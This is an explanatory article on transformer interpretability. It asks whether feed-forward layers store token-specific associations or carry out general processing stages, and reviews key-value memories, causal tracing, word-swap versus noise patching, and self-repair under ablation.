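# Do feed-forward layers in language models store token-specific associations or carry out general processing stages?

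## What a feed-forward layer computes, and the two accounts of it

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A transformer is a stack of layers, each containing an attention layer, which carries information from one word to another, and a feed-forward layer, which transforms the information at each word separately. The feed-forward layer is also called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) or FFN (feed-forward network). Feed-forward layers hold most of a transformer's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, so they presumably hold much of what the model has learned.

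Interpretability researchers have proposed two accounts of what feed-forward layers do. In one, the layers store associations tied to particular words and names, such as the link between the Space Needle and Seattle. In the other, they carry out general processing steps that work the same way whatever the words are, such as joining the fragments of a long word into one unit. Each account combines several claims, and some claims in one are compatible with claims in the other, so the two conflict less than they seem to.

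### Tokens, embeddings and the residual stream

Text enters a model as tokens. A common word is usually a single token, but a rare word or a name is often split into several. The English-German version of the first transformer had a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens. An embedding table gives each token a vector, a list of *d* numbers. In that model, *d* was 512.

From this point on the model carries one vector for each token position, and every layer changes that vector by adding something to it. Researchers call the running vector the residual stream. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) puts the whole process in one line, in which h_ℓ stands for the vector at one position after layer ℓ:

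h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + attention output + feed-forward output

After the last layer the model multiplies the vector by one more matrix, which produces a score for each token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Because every step is an addition, the final vector equals the original embedding plus all the attention outputs and all the feed-forward outputs along the way. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, use this fact to work out how much each component adds to the score of a given next word. (A rescaling step called layer normalisation complicates the sum a little, without changing the picture.)

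Attention is the only part of the model that passes information between positions. At each position, it compares the current vector with those at earlier positions, gives each of them a weight, and adds a weighted mixture of what they contain. The feed-forward layer, as Vaswani and colleagues put it, "is applied to each position separately and identically". Each layer has its own weights and uses them at every position, so it adds the same output to any two positions that hold the same vector.

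### The formula, and why it looks like a memory

With x for the vector that enters the layer, the standard feed-forward layer computes

FFN(x) = W_out φ(W_in x + b_in) + b_out

The matrix W_in expands the *d* numbers of x into a longer list, typically four times as long (from 512 to 2,048 in the first transformer). The function φ then acts on each number separately. One common choice, ReLU, sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the others unchanged. W_out brings the list back down to *d* numbers. The vectors b_in and b_out are constants that training also sets. Each matrix has 4*d*² entries, so the layer has about 8*d*² parameters, compared with 4*d*² for attention. This is how Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, conclude that feed-forward layers hold two-thirds of the parameters.

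Each number in the longer list belongs to one neuron. Neuron *i* has two vectors of its own: k_i, the corresponding row of W_in, and v_i, the corresponding column of W_out. Grouping the formula by neuron gives

FFN(x) = Σ_i φ(k_i · x + b_i) v_i + b_out

The product k_i · x measures how far the input x points in the direction k_i. If the product is large enough, the neuron activates, and the layer adds v_i to the residual stream in proportion to the activation. k_i is the neuron's key, the input pattern that activates it, and v_i is its value.

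Most recent models use a gated form, FFN(x) = W_out [φ(W_in x) ⊙ (W_gate x)], in which ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) found that models with this form predicted missing text better for the same amount of computation. It offered no explanation, attributing the success to "divine benevolence". The PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen model families use one version, SwiGLU, according to *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026). *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) shows that the gated layer's output is still a sum over neurons. Only the activation changes. It is now a product of two matches and can be strongly negative, in which case the layer subtracts the value.

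The sum resembles the formula for a neural memory in older literature. A neural memory is a list of key-value pairs. Given a query, it compares the query with every key, converts the matches into weights that add up to one, and returns the weighted average of the values. Geva and colleagues compared the two formulas and found that they differ only in that the memory normalises its weights with a softmax and the feed-forward layer does not. They also reported that people could recognise patterns in the texts that most activated individual keys. Vaswani and colleagues had already drawn the comparison in an appendix to one version of the paper that introduced the transformer, as Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022) point out in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*. The comparison remains a standard starting point, for example in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026).

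If a key matches the vector at the end of "Space Needle" and its value raises the score of "Seattle", the neuron can be seen as storing a fact, like an entry in an encyclopedia. *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) disputes this view. It argues that the layers hold "token expression patterns", regularities in which tokens occur together, and that these do not amount to knowledge because they do not carry over to other ways of expressing the same fact.

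### Why the algebra cannot settle the matter

The rewriting into keys and values works for any network that has two weight matrices with a nonlinear function between them, so the form of the sum reveals little about what the network does. Two extreme cases show this.

At one extreme the network is a pure lookup table. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) proves that a two-layer ReLU network with 2*n* + *d* weights can give any labels to *n* examples of *d* numbers each. The construction uses *d* weights to project the examples onto a line, where they fall at *n* different points. Another *n* weights give each of *n* neurons a threshold just below one of those points. One more neuron then switches on at each successive example along the line, so the last *n* weights can be set one after another to produce each example's label. Large networks can also memorise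 in practice. In the same paper, standard image classifiers trained on randomly shuffled labels fitted the training data easily but did no better than chance on new images. Random labels have no relationship to the inputs that a network could learn, so it has to memorise the training set to fit them, as *Memorization in image classification* (2026) notes.

At the other extreme no part of the network corresponds to a particular input. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, gives explicit weights with which a two-layer network adds two whole numbers *n* and *m* modulo *p*, that is, on a clock face with *p* hours. The nonlinear function here is squaring. Neuron *k* receives

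cos(2πkn/p + α_k) + cos(2πkm/p + β_k)

and squaring this produces, among other terms, a wave that depends only on the sum of the two numbers, cos(2πk(n + m)/p + α_k + β_k). The value vector of the same neuron has one entry for each possible answer *q*, and that entry is cos(2πkq/p + α_k + β_k). When the network adds up its neurons, the waves reinforce one another at the single answer q = n + m modulo *p*. The phases α_k and β_k are random, so the leftover terms roughly cancel, and they cancel better the more neurons there are. Every neuron has a perfectly good key and value. Yet no neuron holds the answer to any one sum, and the network needs many neurons together for each answer.

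The rule exists because addition has a structure that a network can exploit. There are p^(p²) possible tables of answers for two such inputs, and Gromov observes that the vast majority contain arbitrary numbers. No network could work out the rest of such a table from part of it.

A single network can also move from something like the first case to the second during training, while keeping the same formula, with keys and values throughout. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained a two-layer network on three quarters of all the pairs in this same task. By about step 1,000 it answered the training pairs correctly but failed on pairs that were truly new. As training continued with a penalty on large weights, the network settled into clean waves much like Gromov's, and its accuracy on new pairs rose towards 100%.

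Two details of that experiment matter for language models too. In its memorising phase, the network also answered (*j*, *i*) correctly whenever it had trained on (*i*, *j*), because it adds the two inputs together and so cannot tell their order. An input held out of training can therefore be equivalent, for the network, to one it trained on. The memorising weights also already contained the waves, mixed with other frequencies that training later removed, so the network moved gradually from a memorised list to a general rule.

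Irie and colleagues push the point about algebra further. During training, each step of gradient descent (the standard method of adjusting weights to reduce error) changes a linear layer's weight matrix by the product of an error signal e_t and the input x_t that caused it. The trained layer therefore computes

W x = W_0 x + Σ_t (x_t · x) e_t

where W_0 is the matrix before training. This is a key-value memory with one entry for every example the layer has ever processed. The researchers trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, and wrote each of its layers as a memory with 384,000 entries. The network classified 97% of unfamiliar digits correctly. So a network can be, quite literally, a memory of its training examples and still generalise well. Irie and colleagues add that the key-value form of a linear layer is not unique, since other decompositions of the same matrix give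 other lists of keys and values.

A related argument does not require knowing how the model was trained. A Google DeepMind team that studied how language models recall facts notes that, over any finite set of inputs, one can describe a neuron exactly by listing its output for each one, such as 3 for LeBron James and 1 for Aaron Judge. The whole network is then a sum of lookup tables. This is equally true of a network that generalises. A neuron in an image classifier that responds to vertical edges has such a table, but "vertical edge" is the better description because it also covers images outside the table. Telling a list from a rule therefore requires knowing how the neuron responds to inputs outside the table.

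### Three questions inside the dispute

The claim that feed-forward layers store token-specific associations, and the claim that they carry out general processing stages, differ over at least three things:

1. Does the layer's output depend on the current token alone, or also on the context?
2. Is that dependence a list of separate entries, or one rule that covers many words?
3. Does the layer do one job for nearly all inputs?

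A feed-forward layer reads only one position at a time, but its output can depend on several tokens because the vector at that position has already been through attention. Ferrando and colleagues stress that in the intermediate layers each residual stream represents a mixture of input tokens. Even the first feed-forward layer normally comes after an attention layer. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) describes a case in which attention adds a small signal that depends on the first fragment of a word, and an early feed-forward layer combines this signal with the embedding of the current fragment to build a vector for the whole word.

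How much context matters in a trained model has to be measured. If a layer's output at each token, such as "Needle", were the same in every sentence, a table with one row per vocabulary item could replace the layer without loss. The more the output varies with the sentence, the less accurately such a table would reproduce it.

Even a perfect table of this sort would not settle the second question. The rows might be unrelated, in which case the layer holds a list, or a single matrix applied to each token's embedding might generate them all, in which case the table records a rule. Dependence on context would not settle the question either, because an entry can belong to a sequence of tokens, as with "Space Needle", and a rule can take two inputs, as with modular addition.

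One feed-forward layer in the first transformer is too small to store a separate, arbitrary output for each of 37,000 tokens. At 512 numbers per token, the outputs would need about 19 million weights, and the layer has about 2.1 million. It also has only 2,048 neurons, so it cannot have one for every token. Shorter entries or entries that share parts would fit, and a full list could be spread over many layers. These limits are some reason to expect tokens to share parts, but they do not show that the shared parts amount to a rule.

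The question about jobs is whether layers at different depths do different ones. Early layers may assemble words from fragments, later ones may retrieve what the model has learned about those words, and the last ones may select the next token. Alternatively, each layer may do many jobs, such as one for text about chemistry and another for text about football. A layer with a single job could do it by looking up stored entries or by applying a rule, so evidence that layers specialise does not show how they do their jobs.

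### Definitions, and what each claim predicts

A *token-specific association* is an output that is tied to a particular token or token sequence and can't be predicted from what the layer does for other words. A *shared operation* is a single transformation that gives the right result for many words, including words that weren't used to find it. A *processing stage* is a job that one or more consecutive layers do at a given depth for nearly all inputs. Associations and shared operations are competing explanations of the same output, but a processing stage describes a whole layer and is compatible with either.

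The claims predict different results when the model processes an unfamiliar word, when a synonym replaces a word, and when an experimenter removes all or part of the layer.

| | Unseen word | Synonym | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-specific association | No better than a guess from base rates | The result may fail to carry over | Particular items disappear and others survive |
| Shared operation | The right result | The same kind of change, fitted to the new word | Many words lose the same thing |
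| Processing stage | The layer still attempts its job, well or badly | The same job at the same depth | Nearly all inputs lose one function |

All of these predictions need some care in use.

"Unseen" means different things in different experiments. With a toy network, experimenters can keep some inputs out of training. A language model's training data contains nearly every token in its vocabulary many times, so experimenters usually hold words out of their own analysis instead. They derive the supposed operation from some words and try it on the rest. This is a reasonable test of whether one transformation covers many words, but a weaker test of whether the model could handle a word that was absent from its training data.

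The purest case of storing associations is what Google DeepMind's team calls pure memorisation, where the examples already seen don't help with new ones beyond showing how common each answer is. Knowing that LeBron James plays for the Lakers, for example, is not much help in working out Donovan Mitchell's team. Many tasks mix memorisation with general rules. The team's example is the English plural, where adding "s" usually works but "child" needs its own entry. In mixed tasks, errors on unfamiliar words can help show whether a layer has learned the rule. A layer with a rule and a list of exceptions should produce something like "childs" for an irregular noun missing from the list, whereas a layer with only a list would have no particular tendency to make that error.

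Replacing a word with a synonym tests whether a result depends on wording or meaning. In an example from Niu and colleagues, a model that predicts that dentists treat a toothache should also predict that they treat tooth pain. They also ask for symmetry, so a model that predicts that Ottawa is the capital of Canada should predict that Canada's capital is Ottawa. A key-value pair doesn't guarantee this symmetry, because its key matches one side of the fact and its value supplies the other. Success with a synonym is harder to interpret than failure. If earlier layers have already turned "toothache" and "tooth pain" into nearly the same vector, a single entry will work for both, just as one entry worked for (*i*, *j*) and (*j*, *i*) in the addition network. The experimenter then learns more about the earlier layers than about the layer under study.

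The evidence from ablation, the removal of part of a model, depends heavily on how much researchers remove. Removing a whole layer would harm the model on every sentence whether the layer held a separate entry for each token in the vocabulary or carried out a shared operation. Widespread damage is therefore good evidence that a layer matters for most inputs, and if the damage is always of one kind, good evidence of a stage, but it does not show whether the layer uses token-specific entries or a general rule. Finer ablations can. Goodfire's *understanding memorization via loss curvature* works from the idea that disturbing weights behind memorised content affects few examples, while disturbing weights used for shared processing affects many. A lack of damage is also ambiguous, since another layer may compensate for the loss.

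### A layer that turns names into descriptions

A hypothetical run of layers turns every name into a description of the person named. At the end of each name, these layers add what the model has learned about the person, such as profession, country or team, to the residual stream. Later layers use this information when it is relevant. The run does the same job at the same depth for all names. Removing it would strip every name of its description but hardly affect how the model handles text that mentions nobody. If names are common enough in the model's input, this is a processing stage by any reasonable standard. If they are not, it is at least a stage in the processing of names.

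The information that the layers add at this stage, however, consists of token-specific associations. Nothing in the tokens of "Michael Jordan" implies basketball, and the link can't be derived from other athletes, however many there are. For an invented name, the layers could add at most the generic information that it refers to a person, and perhaps a guess at nationality. If that guess works for names in general, it would be a small shared operation inside the same layers.

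Both accounts are true of such a model, yet two careful researchers could reach opposite conclusions about it. One might remove the layers, find that every name is affected in the same way, and conclude that the layers carry out a general step. The other might try unfamiliar names, find that the description does not appear, and conclude that the layers are a lookup table. Causal tracing, a widely used experiment that restores a layer's original output in a run where the name has been corrupted, could show that the description of a person passes through these layers, but not whether a list or a rule produced it.

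Conversely, a few neurons could carry out a shared operation without their layer being a processing stage. They might turn singular nouns into plurals by one rule that works for nearly every regular noun, including nouns that weren't used to find the rule, while the rest of the layer does unrelated things for other inputs.

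## What restoring a feed-forward layer's output can show

Much of the evidence that feed-forward layers store facts comes from causal tracing, a form of activation patching. Researchers corrupt the input so that the model no longer gives the right answer, restore one or more activations from the original run, and measure how much the probability of that answer recovers. The result shows where in the model the answer depends on the input. What else it shows depends on how they corrupt the input and how many layers they restore at once.

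### Three runs of the model

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed the method on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which a model should continue with "Seattle". They ran the model three times on each prompt:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and the researchers save all its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject, here "Space Needle", and the model will probably get the answer wrong.
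3. In the restoration run, they add the noise again but overwrite one activation, at one token and one layer, with its saved clean value. The rest of the run continues without interference.

Let P(o) be the probability of the correct answer *o* in the clean run, P\*(o) its probability in the corrupted run, and P\*,h(o) its probability in the corrupted run with the clean activation *h* restored. Then

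total effect = P(o) − P\*(o)

indirect effect of h = P\*,h(o) − P\*(o)

Suppose "Seattle" has a probability of 80% in the clean run, 10% in the corrupted run and 45% after restoration. The total effect is 70 percentage points and the indirect effect is 35, so restoring this one activation recovers half of the probability that the noise removed. Some later papers report that fraction instead of the difference in percentage points.

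A large indirect effect means that restoring the activation is enough to recover some of the answer while the rest of the input stays corrupted, not that the model needs that activation. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate the difference with two hypothetical circuits. In the first, either of two components can supply the answer, so restoring one recovers it, but corrupting only one in a clean run does no harm. In the second, the model needs both components, so corrupting either one destroys the answer, but restoring only one doesn't recover it. Restoring a layer alone can therefore have no effect even when the model needs that layer.

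A restored activation also reflects what earlier layers computed. In another of Heimersheim and Nanda's examples, an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron combines the two words and predicts "Prize". Restoring the neuron's output is enough to bring back "Prize", even though the head's output stays corrupted, because the saved value was computed from the head's clean output. Similarly, restoring the output of a feed-forward layer in the middle of a model also restores some of the effects of earlier layers, because the layer's clean output depends on theirs.

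### The original results in GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, using 1,000 facts that the model could complete correctly. The noise reduced the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to about 8.5%. They report an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points.

Restoring the whole residual stream vector at the last token of the subject's name had an unexpected effect in early layers, recovering 8.7 points on average at layer 15. The researchers then restored only the feed-forward outputs or only the attention outputs. At this token, the feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and the attention outputs 1.6. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction.

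The figures for feed-forward and attention outputs come from restoring ten consecutive layers at a time, because restoring a single layer's output had "generally negligible effects". Each result is plotted at the middle of its ten-layer window. The best feed-forward window, centred on the 17th layer, contained about a fifth of the model's feed-forward layers, and restoring it recovered about a third of the total effect.

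The averages also don't show how much facts differ. For an individual prompt, the researchers could usually find a window of feed-forward outputs that nearly restored the original answer, with an average probability of 23.6%. The best window at a fixed location reached only 15.0%. Picking the best of many windows for each prompt inflates the higher figure, but some facts clearly depended on other tokens. The decisive token was "Mitsubishi" for the headquarters of "Mitsubishi Electric" and "Madame" for the place where Madame de Montesson died. The second case looks less like a stored fact about one woman than a guess that would suit many French women, though the trace can't show which it is.

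To test whether the effect depended on the feed-forward layers, the researchers again restored the residual stream vector at the last subject token, but froze the feed-forward outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Restoring vectors from the lowest layers no longer had an effect, which implies that the effect had depended on later feed-forward layers processing those vectors. Vectors from higher layers kept most of their effect, presumably because they already contained what the feed-forward layers add. Freezing attention outputs instead produced no such difference between lower and higher layers.

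In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues ran the freezing test on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. The gap between frozen and unfrozen runs shrank after layer 8. They took this as evidence that layers 3 to 8 recall facts jointly.

These results are good evidence that lower and middle feed-forward layers in these models process a subject's name before later layers use the result. Meng and colleagues also hypothesised that each of these layers takes in an encoding of the subject and outputs memorised properties of it, and they supported the hypothesis with ROME, a method for editing facts in the weights. The tracing results alone would look the same if the layers applied a general rule to the encoding.

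### How the peak depends on the method

Zhang and Nanda (2023) repeated the experiment on GPT-2 XL with variations in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. They compared noise corruption with word-swap corruption, which replaces the subject with another of the same kind, for example by changing "The Eiffel Tower" to "The Colosseum". For this comparison, they assembled 145 pairs of factual prompts. The two prompts in each pair had the same number of tokens but different answers.

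Restoring five feed-forward layers at a time gave a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but the peak hardly stood out with word swaps. Across window sizes, the noise peak was two to five times as high as the word-swap peak.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into states that don't occur in training. Their evidence comes from a different task, in which GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". Certain attention heads copy the name they attend to. On clean sentences, these heads gave the correct name 0.58 of their attention on average. When a swap reversed the roles of the two names, the heads behaved normally and favoured the other name. When noise corrupted the second "John", they split their attention, giving 0.26 to one name and 0.21 to the other. The noise removed the information about which name to copy, but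 it also disrupted the heads that use it. Zhang and Nanda recommend word swaps wherever suitable pairs exist, though they do not claim that results from noise are illusory.

Noise sometimes gives a smaller effect than replacing tokens does. On addition and subtraction in GPT-J, swapping the numbers produced peaks up to four times as sharp as noise did. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies trigger words that make a model switch from English to French. At early layers, restoration recovered much less under noise than when neutral words replaced the trigger. The paper attributes this to noise damaging the trigger's embeddings so badly that attention heads in layers 4 to 7 receive incoherent inputs and can't assemble the signal.

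The location of an effect may be more robust than its size. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026) traced how models that read both images and text judge whether a scene is safe. Noise changed the verdict in fewer than half of the runs. In those runs, the final token's vector came to carry the verdict within two layers of the point found with matched pairs of images. However, that experiment restored whole residual stream vectors, while the dispute here is about the feed-forward outputs alone.

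The apparent importance of the last subject token also depends partly on how researchers measure success. They can track the probability of the correct answer or the logit difference, which is the score of the correct answer ("Paris") minus the score of the swapped-in answer ("Rome"). Zhang and Nanda added up the feed-forward effects over all layers and compared the last subject token with the middle tokens of the subject. With word swaps, the last token's effect was 4.33 times as large as the middle tokens' effect by probability, but only 1.22 times as large by logit difference. With noise, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the middle tokens had the larger effect by logit difference.

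Window size has a similar influence. Zhang and Nanda restored feed-forward layers one at a time, added up the effects of neighbouring layers, and compared the sums with the effects of restoring the same layers together. With the original settings, which used noise to corrupt the prompt and probability as the metric, the peak effect of restoring layers together was 1.40 times the peak of the summed effects for windows of three layers, 1.75 for five and 1.59 for ten. Restoring single layers gave a weak peak in the middle of the model or none.

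Part of this amplification could come from the way scores are converted to probabilities. In an invented example, the correct answer has a probability of 4.7% in the corrupted run, and each of five layers independently adds 1 to its score. Restoring one layer raises the probability to 11.9%, a gain of 7.2 points, and five such gains add up to 36 points. Restoring all five together raises it to 88%, a gain of 83 points, even though the layers do not interact, because the probability climbs fastest in the middle of its range.

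This can't be the whole explanation, because restoring a window of layers typically had an effect at least 20% larger than the sum of the single-layer effects across the combinations tested, including those with logit difference. Zhang and Nanda suggest that restoring neighbouring layers together may also stop corrupted information from flowing between them, or that the layers may together perform a computation that no single layer can. So a peak from a ten-layer window is evidence about the ten layers as a group, and doesn't show that any one of them holds the fact.

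### Replications in 2026

Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they predict each token from the tokens before it. Masked diffusion models instead fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a text, using the tokens on both sides. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, traced facts in two matched pairs of models: LLaMA-3-8B with the diffusion model LLaDA-8B, and Qwen2.5-7B with Dream-7B, whose training started from Qwen's weights. They kept the original noise and the ten-layer windows.

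All four models had the same early site, in the lower and middle feed-forward layers at the last subject token. The effect was weaker in the diffusion models. To check whether lower confidence alone explained this, Park and Jo compared facts to which both models in a pair gave similar clean probabilities. Where that probability was at least 90%, restoration recovered up to 86% of the lost probability in LLaMA and 49% in LLaDA. Where it was between 40% and 50%, the figures were 78% and 14%. They conclude that both kinds of model recall facts in the same place, but that diffusion models distribute recall more widely.

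They also set feed-forward outputs to zero at the last subject token in the two diffusion models, in windows of ten layers. The layers whose removal did the most harm were largely those whose restoration helped most, with rank correlations of 0.95 in LLaDA and 0.98 in Dream. Together, the two tests support the location more strongly than either does alone, because restoration tests whether the outputs are sufficient and removal tests whether they are necessary. The experiment did not include word swaps, so it does not show how much of the effect is specific to each name.

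Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, corrupted the input to LLaDA-8B by replacing the subject with the mask symbol, which the model sees in place of hidden tokens during training. When they restored feed-forward outputs in ten-layer windows, recovery peaked at layers 0 to 8 and again at layers 18 to 25. When they tested layers singly, no feed-forward layer in either range recovered more than about 0.03 of the lost probability. They judged the later peak to be an artefact of adding up many small, redundant contributions.

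The early layers had a large effect only when restored together. Restoring both attention and feed-forward outputs in layers 0 to 8 recovered 0.936 of the lost probability, and restoring only the feed-forward outputs of layers 1 to 8 recovered 0.781. Eight separate effects of 0.03 would add up to only 0.24. Adding the attention output of layer 0 to those eight feed-forward outputs raised the recovery to 0.943. That attention layer mainly brings the wording of the question, such as "is located in", to the position of the subject. This suggests that the feed-forward layers in this model respond to a combination of name and question, which a table indexed by names alone could not do.

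Patching in general has difficulty with effects that depend on several components. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) examines this problem for pairs of attention heads. In 171 of 185 cases, rival hypotheses about how two heads interact differed more than ten times as much (in mean square) when both heads had changed as when only one had. The paper's remedy is to run the interventions that single-site patching leaves out.

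### What a word swap cancels

Patching reveals only what differs between the two runs. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", which finds the components that deal with Merkel as opposed to Biden. It misses components that establish that the answer should be a country, since they do the same thing in both runs.

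An invented example with numbers shows how much this can hide. A model has to complete "The Eiffel Tower is in". One feed-forward layer adds g + s(w) to the scores of "Paris" and "Rome", where *g* is the same for every landmark and s(w) depends on the landmark *w*:

- g = (4, 4)
- s(Eiffel Tower) = (2, 0)
- s(Colosseum) = (0, 2)

The layer's output is therefore (6, 4) for the Eiffel Tower and (4, 6) for the Colosseum. The rest of the model adds nothing to either city's score but gives the word "the" a score of 5. For the Eiffel Tower, the model gives "Paris" a probability of 67%. Without *g*, that probability would fall to 5% and "the" would get almost all the rest. In this model, *g* makes the answer a city, and s(w) determines which city.

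A researcher now swaps in the Colosseum and restores the layer's clean output. The change is

(g + s(w)) − (g + s(w′)) = s(w) − s(w′) = (2, −2)

The common part cancels, and would still cancel if it were (40, 40). A layer that contributed only *g* would show no effect, even though the model would rarely name a city without it.

When noise corrupts the name, the result depends on how the layer responds. If it still detects a landmark of some sort, *g* remains in the corrupted run and cancels again. Otherwise, the layer's output may fall to, say, (1, 1). Restoration then adds (5, 3), most of which comes from *g*.

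Ablations also differ in what they remove. Setting the output to zero removes both parts. Replacing it with the average output for the two landmarks, (5, 5), removes only what distinguishes them and leaves *g* in place. Replacing it with an average over all kinds of text would remove more of *g*, if the layer produces *g* only for landmarks.

| Intervention | Layer's output before and after | Change in score of "Paris" | Change in "Paris" minus "Rome" |
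|---|---|---|---|
| Restoration after word swap | (4, 6) → (6, 4) | +2 | +4 |
| Restoration after noise | (1, 1) → (6, 4) | +5 | +2 |
| Ablation to zero | (6, 4) → (0, 0) | −6 | −2 |
| Ablation to landmark average | (6, 4) → (5, 5) | −1 | −2 |

A common part like this might explain some of the gap that Zhang and Nanda found between noise and word swaps, since restoring the layer's output raises the score of "Paris" more after noise. But it can't explain the whole gap, because it raises both cities' scores equally and so cancels out of the logit difference under either corruption. After the usual division by the total effect, the toy layer scores exactly 1 in both cases, yet Zhang and Nanda found a much higher peak with noise on that measure too. Either later layers need something like *g* to use s(w), or, as Zhang and Nanda suspect, noise does other kinds of damage.

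Word-swap patching is therefore well suited to finding what a feed-forward layer does differently for different names, but it almost never detects a processing step that adds the same thing to every name. The low word-swap peaks in GPT-2 XL are thus no evidence against such a step.

A large word-swap effect also doesn't show that a layer stores separate entries. Suppose that earlier layers have already computed roughly where each landmark is, so that the vector entering the layer contributes (1, 0) to the two scores for the Eiffel Tower and (0, 1) for the Colosseum. The layer doubles its input and adds *g*. Its outputs are again (6, 4) and (4, 6), so the word-swap result is the same, but the layer contains no facts about landmarks. It would also score Rome higher for the Pantheon without a new entry, because earlier layers have already placed the Pantheon in Rome.

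A general rule *f* that gives different outputs for different words can also produce a large patching effect. Patching measures the difference between its outputs for two words, f(w) − f(w′), which can be as large as the difference between two memorised entries. Only testing more words can distinguish a general rule from memorised entries.

### When other components compensate

Ablation to zero doesn't cancel the common part, but its own weakness is that when one component of a language model is removed, others often make up for part of the loss. Researchers call this self-repair or backup behaviour.

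McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied how later layers compensate for an ablated one in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts. They ablated a layer by replacing its output with its output from other prompts, then measured how much each later layer contributed directly to the score of the model's preferred answer. In their examples, after they ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer contributed more. Late feed-forward layers normally lower the preferred answer's score, and after the ablation they lowered it less. In the middle of the model, these two changes together made up for about 70% of the lost score.

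A component's direct effect is the amount that its output adds to the correct answer's score without passing through later components. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, use it to define

self-repair = change in the answer's score − change in the component's direct effect

If an attention head directly contributes 0.5 to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. In measurements of individual attention heads in several families of models on ordinary text, self-repair was common but incomplete. Perhaps 30% of it came from the final normalisation step, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head's output tends to shrink the residual stream, so the division enlarges whatever remains. Self-repair also varied greatly between tokens, even for the same head, and sometimes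 exceeded the head's direct contribution.

The word "repair" suggests that the model reacts to damage. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does not. They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In Llama-3-8B, a single feed-forward neuron in layer 18 accounted for about 53% of the total effect on the verdict. Instead of deleting such neurons, Ahmad and colleagues adjusted their signal in steps. On their scale the normal signal is 1, a signal that favours neither answer is 0, and the signal for the opposite answer is −1. The contribution of a later component then followed a nearly straight line:

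contribution = constant + γ × signal

On the true-or-false task, Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later components. Of these, 68 had a slope γ clearly different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. A component with a negative slope counteracts the neuron even in the intact model. When the neuron's signal is removed, the component counteracts it less, which looks like repair. The normalisation step explained at most 4.5% of the response. In GPT-2 small, on sentences like the one about John and Mary, seven of the ten attention heads that the intervention could reach responded linearly, all with negative slopes. The proportions from the true-or-false task may not hold elsewhere, because the components were chosen for promoting or suppressing words connected with truth and falsity.

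Their scale also exposes a problem with comparing ablations across prompts. If a neuron's activation is *a* for the current prompt and *a*′ for the matching prompt with the opposite answer, setting it to a value *v* produces a signal of

(2v − a − a′) / (a − a′)

Suppose the two activations are 2 and −2. Setting the neuron to zero gives a signal of 0, which only removes the information. If the activations are 4 and 2, setting the neuron to zero gives a signal of −3, far beyond its normal value for the opposite answer. The same ablation can therefore distort the signal much more for one prompt than for another, even though the neuron may be doing the same job in both.

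Both problems make the loss of particular items weaker evidence of token-specific associations. A shared operation could produce the same uneven losses if other components compensate more for some words than for others, or if the ablation is stronger for some prompts. Before treating losses confined to a few words as evidence of separate entries, researchers need to rule out both possibilities, for instance by measuring the layer's direct effect on the words that survived.

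## What happens when the words are changed

We can't distinguish a stored association from a shared operation by patching between two names, so the most direct test is to change the words of a prompt while keeping the task the same. A stored association for "Space Needle" should fail for a synonym or a new landmark, whereas a shared operation should still give the right result.

Researchers have changed the subject's name, the phrasing of the question, the form of the answer and the language. A result can hold under one of these changes and fail under another, so it matters which change an experiment made.

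### Several words crossed with several tasks

A word swap cancels whatever a layer contributes equally to both names. A crossed design measures every combination of several words and several tasks, so this shared contribution stays visible. The table below uses hypothetical values to show how much one feed-forward layer adds to the score of "Paris" for three landmarks and three questions.

| | Which city? | Which country? | Built when? | Mean |
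|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower | 10 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Colosseum | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Space Needle | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Mean | 6 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Each number is a sum of four parts:

score = overall mean + task part + word part + pair part

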